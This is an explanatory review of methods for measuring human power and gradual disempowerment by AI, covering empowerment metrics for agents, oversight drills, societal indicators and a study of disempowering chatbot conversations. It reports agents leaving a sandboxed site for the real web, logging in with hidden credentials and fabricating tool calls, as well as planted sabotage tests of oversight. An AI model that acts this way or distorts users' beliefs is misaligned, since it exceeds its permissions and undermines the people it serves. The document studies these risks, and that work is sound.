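Effective empowerment depends on how an agent behaves, so it reflects the agent's skill as well as its surroundings. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting lowered the agents' score in a grid from 0.19 bits to 0.01. Adding boxes or disks widened the gap between the score and the maximum given by the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

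The rank correlation between empowerment and task performance was only 0.39 on a set of simulated websites when all the results were pooled, and 0.71 on a customer-service test in which agents call software tools. Measures of variety did worse. One that measured how widely an agent's visits were spread had a correlation of −0.71 with performance on the customer-service test, because the more capable models made fewer different tool calls. This is a reason to be cautious about substitutes like the one Du and colleagues used.

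Empowerment estimates were misleading for similar reasons in some cases. One model, Qwen2.5, did badly at tasks on a copy of the discussion site Reddit but still had a high score. In 40 per cent of its runs it had left the copy for real websites, where its clicks led to many different pages unrelated to the task. In the retail part of the customer-service test, where every model failed more than 90 per cent of the time, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones because they made up tool calls, and different mistakes produced different error messages. This is the same problem as with the board of useless toggles, though nobody designed this test to produce it.

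Song and colleagues also hid a username and password on a website and let agents look for them. One agent, GPT-4o with a short memory, logged in during 137 of 182 tasks. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. This clear difference suggests that the method could flag when an agent gains access to something, even if nobody had listed such moments beforehand. But the true value of this quantity can't be negative, so the estimates for invalid attempts were too low by at least 0.09 bits on average, a third of the score for valid ones. Comparisons within one experiment therefore look more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

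All these figures describe the agents' influence, which may be largely unrelated to the influence of the people who use them. In the second town, the AI system that runs the administration would have high empowerment while the residents had none. The same method could in principle take the residents' actions as its input, but it would need many records of people in similar situations doing different things, and it would still miss options that nobody had tried.

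### A coding assistant and its users

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used a much rougher approximation to train an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. They reasoned that a piece of text can't carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about the text itself. If a language model can easily predict what a programmer will type next, typing it gives her little influence over the finished program. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

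To train the assistant, they took existing programs, cut each one off at a random point and looked at what came next. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose probability, according to a language model, stayed above 2^(−η). The version they gave to users had η = 4, so the probability had to stay above 1 in 16.

Predictability only puts an upper limit on influence. A programmer can give a variable any of a hundred names, which makes the name hard to predict, but the program runs the same way whichever she picks. So an assistant trained this way may stop at choices that don't matter, although it should seldom write past ones that do.

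Eighteen people tried the assistant and a comparison assistant in a double-blind study. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the special training, limited to 20 *tokens* (words or parts of words) per suggestion. Each person worked on one of two programming problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
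|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was 14 people to 4. Ellis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.015, which is for a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.03. Participants also found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, by 11 to 7, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

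The figure for deleted text is less impressive than it looks, because the trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long and left less to delete. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22 per cent of what they accepted from the trained assistant and 16 per cent of what they accepted from the other. We also can't tell from the study whether people liked the choice of stopping points or just liked shorter and less frequent suggestions.

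None of these numbers estimates the users' empowerment. How much people enjoy a tool may not reflect how much it lets them do. A direct test would compare how often programmers succeed at writing many different programs with and without the assistant.

The team ran a test of that kind with a language model, Gemma 3, in place of the programmer. Over 554 programming problems, assistants trained by their method raised Gemma's success rate by an average of 192 per cent compared with a more conventionally trained baseline. If we treat each problem as a possible goal, the success rate is the programmer's average capability, so the simulation came closer to measuring power than the study with real users did. However, the simulated programmer could write at most ten tokens per turn for fifty turns, so it could finish a program of more than 500 tokens only by accepting suggestions. This limit probably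 made a good assistant more valuable to it than to a person. Gemma had also written the programs that the assistants trained on, so they had learned what was predictable for that model rather than for human programmers.

### A lower limit from usage records

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a lower limit on goal revelation, the number of bits that an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. The calculation uses records of how people use a system that is already running, without a simulator or a neural network.

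An analyst divides the records into windows, such as one session each, and lists N possible goals, which may overlap. For each window, she notes which goal the user was pursuing and which goals on the list came true. She then calculates P, the share of windows in which the pursued goal came true, and the chance hit rate q, the average number of goals that came true per window divided by N. q is how often a goal picked at random from the list would have come true.

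To see where the limit comes from, imagine shuffling the records, so that each user's goal is paired with what happened in some randomly chosen window. Goal revelation measures, in bits, how much the real pairs differ from the shuffled ones. Suppose we ignore everything about a pair except whether the goal came true. The answer is yes with probability P for the real pairs and q for the shuffled ones. Throwing information away can never make two sets of records look more different, so the difference that remains is a lower limit:

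goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − q)].

The formula assumes that all N goals are equally likely. With 16 goals, there are at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits to reveal. If an average of 1.6 goals come true per window, q is 0.1. When users attain 80 per cent of the goals they pursue, the limit is

0.8 log₂ 8 + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.9) ≈ 2.40 − 0.43 = 1.97 bits.

When they succeed 50 per cent of the time, it falls to 0.74 bits, and it is 0 when they succeed 10 per cent of the time, because trying then makes no difference. In Barry's terms, q is roughly the users' luck and P − q is their decisiveness.

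If users *never* attain the goal they pursue, the limit rises again, to 0.15 bits, because an observer can still learn about the goal by ruling out whatever came true. The limit therefore applies to goal revelation and not to power, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present it as a way to monitor the power that users retain. Analysts should always report P and q with it, since a figure above zero is good news only if P is larger than q. Because goal revelation can't exceed empowerment, the figure is also a lower limit on the users' empowerment.

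The limit can also rise without users getting better at attaining their goals. If they still attain 50 per cent of their goals but fewer other goals come true along the way, so that q drops from 0.1 to 0.05, the limit rises from 0.74 to 1.20 bits.

Software can often label which goals came true by searching the records for recognisable patterns of events, such as a payment followed by a receipt. Labelling what each user was pursuing is harder. Somebody has to ask the user, preferably before the outcome is known, or infer the goal from the user's requests. Inferring it from the outcome would be circular, because users would then appear to succeed nearly every time.

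More windows also make the estimate more precise. If 50 out of 100 users succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, and the limit anywhere from 0.45 to 1.08 bits. With 10,000 windows, the range for the limit narrows to about 0.71 to 0.77 bits.

The calculation also assumes that people's goals affect events only through their actions. Suppose residents want their roads gritted when it is icy, and the council grits them whenever it is icy, regardless of requests. In the records, this wish would come true far more often than chance, even though no resident had any influence. To avoid this mistake, an analyst would have to compare only windows that began in the same situation, which would leave fewer windows for each comparison.

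People may also stop pursuing goals they can no longer attain. Suppose users can at first attain any one of 16 goals with certainty in each window. Their individual power and its lower limit are both 4 bits. An AI system then makes eight of the goals impossible, which reduces their power to 3 bits. While people keep trying for all 16, they fail half the time, and the limit drops to 1.52 bits. After a year, they pursue only the eight goals that are still possible. Every attempt now succeeds, and if the analyst shortens her list to match, the limit rises to 3 bits. If she keeps the old list and still assumes that all 16 goals are equally likely, she gets 4 bits, the same as before the eight goals were lost.

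## What could be measured in a whole society?

The calculations so far all began with a list of states, actions and possible goals. Nobody can draw up such a list for a country of fifty million people, so measuring power on that scale requires proxies, which are observable quantities that should change when power does. Most proposals lack an explanation of why their proxy should track power.

### Indicators of AI's growing role

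Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence gradually as AI systems replace them, and they suggest indicators for the economy, culture and politics. The right-hand column of the table is a reconstruction of what must be true for each indicator to be evidence about steerable outcomes, meaning outcomes that become likely because people aim at them.

| Indicator | What it assumes about steering |
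|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | People steer the economy by earning, spending and withholding their labour |
| Share of major company decisions that AI systems make | Whoever makes a decision determines which way it goes |
| Money that AI systems spend without supervision | Nobody fixed the purpose of the spending beforehand |
| Wealth of AI-heavy industries compared with others | Wealth buys influence, and most people have no share in it |
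| Share of popular content that AI systems mainly produce | Producers decide what content promotes, and audiences follow |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI systems | These relationships change what people believe or want |
| Changes in how culture passes from person to person | People can keep or drop a custom only while they pass it on themselves |
| Complexity of legislation | People can't control what they can't understand |
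| Role of AI systems in courts, policymaking and security | Officials who stop doing a task lose control of its result |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Nothing further, since this is already a claim about steering |

The last row is what we want to know, but listing it as an indicator doesn't settle how to measure it. The other rows are easier to observe but can mislead. Suppose workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 50 per cent while the economy doubles in size. Workers can now buy two-thirds more, but their spending directs a smaller share of what the economy produces, and a strike would probably threaten a smaller share too. Complexity is also ambiguous. Tax codes were hard to read long before AI, and a citizen with a reliable AI system to explain a bill might understand more of a long law than her parents understood of a short one.

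A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already collects similar indicators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency with a single number, from 0 for no meaningful agency to 1 for strong and effective influence. The paper notes that this number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest, and that depending on automated systems need not lead to disempowerment.

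*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, comes closer to the measures of group power. It recommends tracking how many members of *decisive coalitions*, the groups able to settle a matter, are human. Suppose a bank's credit committee has five seats and decides by majority. With AI systems in two seats, the three people can still force any result if they agree. When a third seat goes to an AI system, the human share of seats falls from 60 to 40 per cent, but the people's power to force a result falls from 1 bit to 0. A chart of the human share would show a steady decline, without showing when the people lost control.

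### Why adoption is weak evidence

The LessWrong post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed indicators don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everybody used AI to write all their code, they might lose nothing that matters to them, and many would be pleased to have the work done for them. Kulveit and colleagues also treat it as an open research question how to tell when AI augments people and when it displaces their influence.

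One example of the difficulty is the AI company Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale, devised by the research institute Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on internal work records, including Slack messages, and put none of the measured work at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that AI collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the research work.

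Two companies could both report 26 per cent on the index. At one, a researcher who wants a different experiment gets it the same afternoon, and would notice if the results were wrong. At the other, researchers approve plans they no longer understand, and nobody remembers how to run the experiments by hand. The people in the first company may have more power than before, since they can pursue projects they once had no time for. The index doesn't distinguish between the companies because it measures who does the work and gives little information about what would happen if the researchers wanted something else.

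In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish the extent of automation from the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and give researchers more time to check things. It could also widen the gap if AI systems produce more work than people can review, or if people lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot mistakes. One of the simpler records they suggest is a list of what AI systems may do with and without human approval. An investigator could use this list to find where people are supposed to be in control and test whether they are.

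Anthropic also published figures on oversight. According to Mint, automated monitors screened more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. Each week, a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors missed most of what they should have caught.

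### Do outcomes follow wishes?

A more direct approach is to check whether policy changes when people want something different. The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes to United States policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, their proxy for economic elites. They also recorded where powerful interest groups stood and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

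When Gilens and Page tested each group's support separately, it predicted whether the government adopted a proposal. On a scale where every predictor runs from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. When they put all three into one model, the coefficients became 0.03, 0.76 and 0.56, so the apparent influence of average citizens almost vanished. The government adopted about 18 per cent of proposals that one in five affluent people favoured and about 45 per cent of those that four in five favoured. For average citizens, the adoption rate stayed near 30 per cent however many of them were in favour. If we read these rates as effects, which is generous, the affluent score 0.27 on Dahl's measure of power and average citizens score roughly zero.

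The critics mostly began with the fact that the two income groups want similar things. The groups' support for the proposals had a correlation of 0.78, which makes it hard for any statistical model to separate their effects. Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulations to argue that the test can greatly underestimate the influence of people in the middle. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, instead counted how often majorities of the two groups agreed. The middle and the affluent were on the same side of 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the remaining 185, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent.

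That is about 98 wins to 87, a split that a fair coin could easily produce. But it doesn't show that the two groups have equal power. In each of these disputes, one group wanted a change and the other opposed it. Most proposed changes fail, so a group could win often just by opposing change more often than the other group.

Peter Enns (2015) argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that if the affluent and people in the middle tend to prefer the same proposals, a government that listened only to the affluent would still give people in the middle much of what they want. This is a fair defence of how well policy matches opinion, but it doesn't show that average citizens have power. Gilens and Page had themselves called this "democracy by coincidence", and in Barry's terms it is luck. People in the middle would find out how much of their success was luck only if the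 affluent came to want something else, which could happen if, say, the owners of AI systems stopped needing other people's labour.

Policy can also match public opinion closely when opinion has had no effect on it. A recession may turn both voters and ministers in favour of public works, with neither influencing the other. Politicians may persuade voters to want policies the politicians already planned to adopt, and an AI system that wrote much of what voters read could have the same effect.

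In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2018), Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw examined eight decades of data from the American states. They found that more liberal public opinion in a state predicted later shifts toward more liberal policy, but the response each year was small and large shifts took many years. A test of responsiveness within a single year could therefore detect almost no effect, even where voters do steer policy over the long run.

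Comparing places also helps. Suppose support for free school meals jumps in 20 districts and stays level in 20 others. The number of districts offering free meals rises from 5 to 11 in the first group and from 5 to 7 in the second. That is a rise of 30 percentage points where opinion changed and 10 where it didn't, so the estimated effect of the change in opinion is 20 points, or 0.2 on Dahl's scale. The estimate is wrong if whatever changed people's minds, perhaps a rise in child poverty, also influenced officials directly.

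### Planted errors, appeals and drills

Investigators can test some kinds of control without waiting for people's wishes to change. They can create a situation in which people ought to be able to change the result, and see whether they do.

The simplest version tests human overseers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when people must approve each decision, a large volume of decisions turns review into rubber-stamping. Approval records don't reveal this, because a reviewer who approves 99 per cent of an AI system's decisions may be carefully checking a good system or not checking at all. The LessWrong post suggests sending overseers examples they should flag and counting how many they let through. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test for AI research, in which someone instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws and investigators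 record the percentage of attempts that the company's oversight catches.

They also suggest rechecking finished work and comparing the share with defects at each level of oversight. This takes less setup than planting errors, but companies presumably check their riskiest work most closely, which could make oversight look useless or even harmful. Planting errors avoids this problem if the investigator assigns them to reviewers at random.

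According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), catching errors depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work. A test that ends when the overseer flags an error covers only the first two. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly objects that planted errors will mostly resemble failures people already expect, and that institutions may fail to act on errors they have correctly identified. Staff might fear liability, for instance, or respond too late. So the investigator should follow each planted error until somebody corrects the decision or the deadline passes.

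The choice of which errors to plant matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise AI agents as they run, because agents act over many steps and reviewing their outputs alone can't reliably catch their mistakes. A caseworker might catch every wrong date of birth in a finished file and still miss that the agent had consulted the wrong register.

Tests can also make people more alert than they normally are. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which people looked for targets in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. If real errors turn up in one case in a thousand and an investigator plants errors in one case in ten, the test will probably overstate the share of errors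 the reviewer normally catches. Planting fewer errors makes the test more realistic, but collecting enough cases then takes longer. Evidence from ordinary work is also scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that empirical research has concentrated on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and has only begun to look at how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

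The success rate of appeals doesn't show on its own whether the appeals process works. If 40 per cent of appeals against automated decisions succeed, the process may be effective, or the original decisions may be bad and only some of the appeals that deserved to succeed did. An investigator can test the process by submitting cases that independent experts agree should win, along with a few that should lose. If every test case deserved to win, an office that granted all appeals without considering them would pass.

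Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. An organisation can test this with a drill, switching the AI system off for a set period and recording how much of the work people complete, how fast and with how many mistakes. A two-day drill with hand-picked staff, announced a month ahead, is weak evidence of whether the organisation could manage for a year. The investigator also has to check that nobody is quietly using another AI system from the same supplier.

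All these tests cost money, and some could hurt people if a planted error affected a real decision. They work better in hospitals, banks and government offices than in culture, where nobody can plant a false value and wait for a supervisor to correct it.

### What people report

In the World Values Survey, which researchers have run in dozens of countries since the 1980s, people rate from 1 to 10 how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. The OECD's *Building Trust to Reinforce Democracy* (2022) reports that about three in ten people surveyed across 22 countries thought the political system let people like them have a say in what the government does.

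These questions have long histories and are cheap to repeat. However, they measure subjective empowerment, which can persist after people lose real control, or fall when only their hopes have changed. The answers might be more useful if the questions were specific and had a right answer, such as "If the office refused your claim by mistake, what would you do next, and how long would it take?" An investigator could then compare what people expect with what happens to a test appeal.

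The LessWrong post also suggests asking how well people can predict what a system will do. It compares an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results. The second person is choosing, but more as a curator does. Researchers could test this by having people describe a result in advance and asking strangers to score how closely the finished work matches the description, which would come close to measuring a capability.

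### What conversations with an AI system show

Companies that run AI systems have a lot of evidence about how people use those systems. Anthropic (2026), for example, publishes measures of how much autonomy users give Claude. Like the 26 per cent figure, these measures mainly describe delegation. A study of the same company's users instead examined whether conversations could lead people away from their own judgement.

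Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. One conversation seldom reveals a person's real values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each of these:

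- Reality distortion: the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, as when the AI system confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to the AI system, for instance by asking it whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that express her values, such as what to write to a partner.

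Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Reality distortion potential was rated severe most often, in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe ratings for the other two were rarer but still above one in ten thousand. About one conversation in 300 involved a user rated severely vulnerable, which the study treats as a risk factor, not as disempowerment itself.

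The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of at least one kind was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent for health and under 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. In some of the worst cases, users asked over 50 to 100 exchanges for the exact wording of romantic messages and instructions on when to send them.

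Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had been realised. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting an alleged conspirator. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values, and some said "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. The researchers think these figures are too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

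The rates are rough for other reasons as well. Over 95 per cent of the ratings by Opus 4.5 were within one level of a human rating, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation that wasn't severe. Small error rates also matter because severe conversations are so rare. The 0.076 per cent figure corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and wrongly rating one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would alone produce about 750 severe ratings. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their results as precise estimates.

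To look for a trend, the study rated over 500,000 conversations on which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, sharply around June 2025, and it also rose within the riskiest topics. Conversations may have become more harmful, but the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

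Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more than average. Their approval was also above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values, which they often regretted. A customer satisfaction survey would therefore have missed much of what the study was designed to detect.

None of this measures power as what people could bring about. Sharma and colleagues say that their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities, and that a prisoner can be situationally empowered if she sees her circumstances clearly and acts on her own values. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless the person needed it to perceive, judge or act well. A town that had handed its administration to an AI system could therefore get a perfect score. The study is useful because it covers influence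 on what people believe and want, which lists of attainable outcomes leave out.

### A sketch for one institution

An imaginary benefits agency shows how the tests could fit together. In all forty of its local offices, the same AI system proposes a decision on each claim for a caseworker to approve. Claimants can appeal to a human panel, and an elected council sets the rules. All the numbers that follow are invented.

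The first example is a claimant who wants a payment she is entitled to. The two possible outcomes are that she receives it by the legal deadline or that she doesn't. Auditors run four tests, using fictional claims when they need to introduce a mistake deliberately.

| Test | Result | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts re-check the system's proposals on valid claims | It approved 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
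| Auditors plant wrong refusals among caseworkers' files | Caseworkers spotted 120 of 200, and 108 ended in payment | 0.54 |
| Auditors follow up people whose valid claims the agency refused | 40 of the 80 who wanted to appeal filed properly | 0.50 |
| Auditors submit appeals that should succeed | 70 of 100 succeeded in time | 0.70 |

The claimant's capability is the chance that the system gets her case right, plus the chance that a caseworker corrects it if not, plus the chance that an appeal does:

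0.90 + 0.10 × 0.54 + 0.10 × 0.46 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ 0.97.

If the system wrongly refuses her, the chance that people correct the mistake is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.35 ≈ 0.70. Both figures assume that planted mistakes are about as easy to catch as real ones.

Suppose the auditors return two years later. The system now gets 95 per cent of valid claims right, but caseworkers have come to trust it, and only 18 of 200 planted refusals end in payment. Appeals work as before. The claimant's capability is still 0.97, because the better system makes up for the worse checking. But the chance that people correct a wrong refusal has dropped from 0.70 to 0.41. Neither payment statistics nor a survey of claimant satisfaction would show this drop.

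The council's power over the agency needs a different test. Suppose there are four lawful ways to treat late forms: reject them, send a warning, allow an extra month, or accept them at any time. The council orders each rule in ten offices chosen at random, and auditors check three months later which rule decisions actually follow. (The trial affects real claimants, so the council should include only rules it would be willing to adopt.) The current rule, rejection, is in force in all ten offices that were told to keep it. The warning is in force in nine of its ten offices, the extra month in eight and open-ended acceptance in only three, because the system has no setting for it and staff have to correct each file by hand. With Heitzig and Potham's formula at ζ = 2 and no discounting, the council has

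log₂(1² + 0.9² + 0.8² + 0.3²) = log₂ 2.54 ≈ 1.35 bits,

out of a possible 2. From the same records, the lower limit that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive would be 0.79 bits.

Ten offices per rule is a small sample. With three successes out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, although the council's score would range only from 1.30 to 1.52 bits. A bigger worry is that all forty offices use the same system. A software update could make every office ignore the same order at once, and forty results from one version can't be used to estimate that risk.

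Drills show how much of the council's power would survive without the system. Suppose twelve offices each work without it for a month, and nine of them decide their claims on time under whatever rule the council chose. The capability for each rule is then 0.75, and the council would have log₂(4 × 0.75²) ≈ 1.17 bits, not much less than it has now. If only three offices managed this, the council would have −2 bits. An agency with that result could pass every other test and still leave the council dependent on the system for almost everything.

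Residents' power over the agency also depends on the council. The council can get the warning letter nine times in ten. If a clear change in public opinion leads the council to order a new rule only one time in four, residents who want the letter get it with a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 0.23.

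## Could these measures show that human power is declining?

The auditors of the benefits agency could compare their two visits because the decisions had stayed the same. Over decades, the decisions change too. Suppose a society faces three yes-or-no decisions and its people make all of them by vote. Fifty years later, new technology has added seven more. People now make four of the ten, and AI systems make the other six. People's power has risen from 3 bits to 4, but their share of the decisions has fallen from 100 to 40 per cent.

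### Absolute and relative power

The rise to 4 bits means that people can decide more than before. Heitzig and Potham would defend this figure, since under one of their axioms, adding a goal a person can't attain leaves her score unchanged. If AI systems always settle the new matters the same way, the combinations people can't get add nothing to the sum. Pratto's definition of power as the possibility of meeting one's goals supports the same conclusion. A patient who can now choose a cure has gained something, whatever else AI systems decide.

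The fall to 40 per cent shows that people decide a smaller share of what happens. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI, the state, enterprises and people as four centres of power, and describes power among them as relational rather than absolute. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) goes further and defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that humans receive. But a share alone is a poor guide to what people can do. By the second paper's definition, a village in a famine has full economic power if it has no AI workers, while a rich country whose people live on dividends from automated firms has none.

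Shares matter most when people and AI systems compete for something scarce. Suppose people's income doubles from 100 to 200, while the income of firms run by AI systems rises from 0 to 1,800. If land goes to bidders in proportion to their spending, people end up with a tenth of it, although they are twice as rich. Kulveit and colleagues describe competition for land, energy and raw materials as one route to *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. A falling share can therefore be an early sign of an absolute loss. The paper also cites Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough protection, since England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

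Their milder category, *relative disempowerment*, covers a falling share of power and also the case where citizens still vote but can no longer influence how the state governs them. If their votes once settled three yes-or-no questions and now settle none, their power has dropped from 3 bits to 0, which is an absolute loss even if the state treats them well.

Both figures also depend on conventions. People's share is 40 per cent if measured by the matters they settle, but 1.6 per cent if measured by the combinations they can choose among (16 of 1,024). For the absolute figure, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives −2 bits instead of 4 if the goal family covers all ten matters and the AI systems' six decisions are as unpredictable as coin tosses (with ζ = 2 and no discounting). Empowerment is 4 bits in both cases.

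### When the list of outcomes changes

The fall from 100 to 40 per cent comes partly from the denominator, which counts only the matters anyone could decide at the time. Seven of today's ten matters didn't exist at the earlier date, when people settled the other three. If we count all ten matters at both dates, people's share rises from 30 to 40 per cent, because they now settle four.

Statisticians who measure the cost of living have a similar problem, because shops keep selling new things. They can price a fixed basket of goods, or compare neighbouring years using goods sold in both and link the results. Either method could work for power. Suppose that two of the four matters people settle today were on the original list. Their power has then fallen from 3 bits to 2 on that list, but risen from 3 to 4 on the full list. It is best to report the loss of one old matter and the gain of two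 new ones separately, since reporting a net gain of 1 bit means assuming that the new matters make up for the old one.

A fixed list gradually goes out of date because it keeps items nobody cares about any more, such as sending a telegram. A linked series can miss a loss altogether if officials drop a matter from the list in the year people lose control of it, perhaps by reclassifying it as technical.

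The choice of starting date matters too. Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI system could treat long-term human power as a constraint, either never letting it decrease or never letting it fall below its starting value. If power rose from 3 bits to 5 and then returned to 3, that would break the first rule but not the second. A society that compared its power only with the level on a fixed date could lose everything it had gained since then without recording a decline.

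### When wishes change

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, which people form by ceasing to want what they can't have. The fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the powerful can exercise power by shaping what others want, so that no dispute arises. He called this the third dimension of power, after winning open disputes and keeping issues off the agenda.

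Scoring possible goals instead of actual ones deals with part of the problem. The fox can't get the grapes whether he wants them or not, so he can't raise his score by giving up on them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a variant in which an AI system learns people's actual goals and gives those more weight, which would bring the problem back. Once people gave up on what they had lost, the weight would move to what they could still get, and their score would recover. The lower limit from usage records can recover in the same way.

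Even with equal weights, the score can miss how persuading some people affects those who still disagree. Suppose one of 101 voters wants to replace the council. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, her side wins 54 per cent of the time. If a campaign leaves each of them with only a 40 per cent chance of voting for change, her side wins about 3 per cent of the time. Her individual power doesn't change, because the formula averages over everything the others might want. But her prospects would fall just as far if the others had changed their minds after a fair debate. An analyst who counted only the campaign as a loss of power would have to judge how people formed their opinions.

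Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the area is degraded scrubland, or lead her to put economic needs first, against her own values. Her comment to the planning office counts for as much as it did before, so an option-based score stays the same. Asking her might not reveal the change either, because when users in their study appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

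The best reply is to test wishes separately. Elster pointed out that resignation can be reversed, whereas a change of mind from experience usually can't. An investigator could restore a lost option in randomly chosen districts and see whether demand for it returns. If residents who had seemed indifferent to night buses start asking for them once their vote counts again, their indifference was probably resignation. If they stay indifferent, the result is ambiguous, because they may have learned that they don't need night buses or the influence on them may have lasted. The test is also impossible for options that nobody can restore.

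### When a score stays flat and then drops

A city's AI system runs its water supply and obeys the council. Twelve engineers can still run the pumps by hand, which takes at least five of them. Even if the system fails, the council can therefore force any of eight ways of managing the supply, which gives it a forceable score of 3 bits. One engineer retires each year and the city hires no replacements. The forceable score stays at 3 bits for seven years and drops to 0 in the eighth, when only four engineers remain. Empowerment stays at 3 bits throughout because the system keeps obeying.

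*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could shrink so subtly that people cede authority before anyone notices. It suggests that methods like time-series forecasting might eventually give earlier warning, once researchers have formally defined gradual disempowerment. But extrapolating a flat series only predicts that it will stay flat. In the city, the series to forecast is the number of engineers above the minimum, which falls by one a year. That minimum is hard to find for a whole society, and Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised as an open research question.

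Another reply is to score the future as well as the present. If we average the council's forceable bits over all future years, discounting by 10 per cent a year, the score is 1.71 bits eight years before the loss, 1.03 bits four years before and 0.30 bits one year before. This score shows the decline early, but only if the forecast is right about hiring. An official who assumed that the city would recruit engineers in time would still report 3 bits.

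A drop may also be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A city that could train five new engineers in two years is in a much better position than one that has scrapped its manual controls, although both score 0 bits today. A forceable score with a two-year time limit would differ between the two cities.

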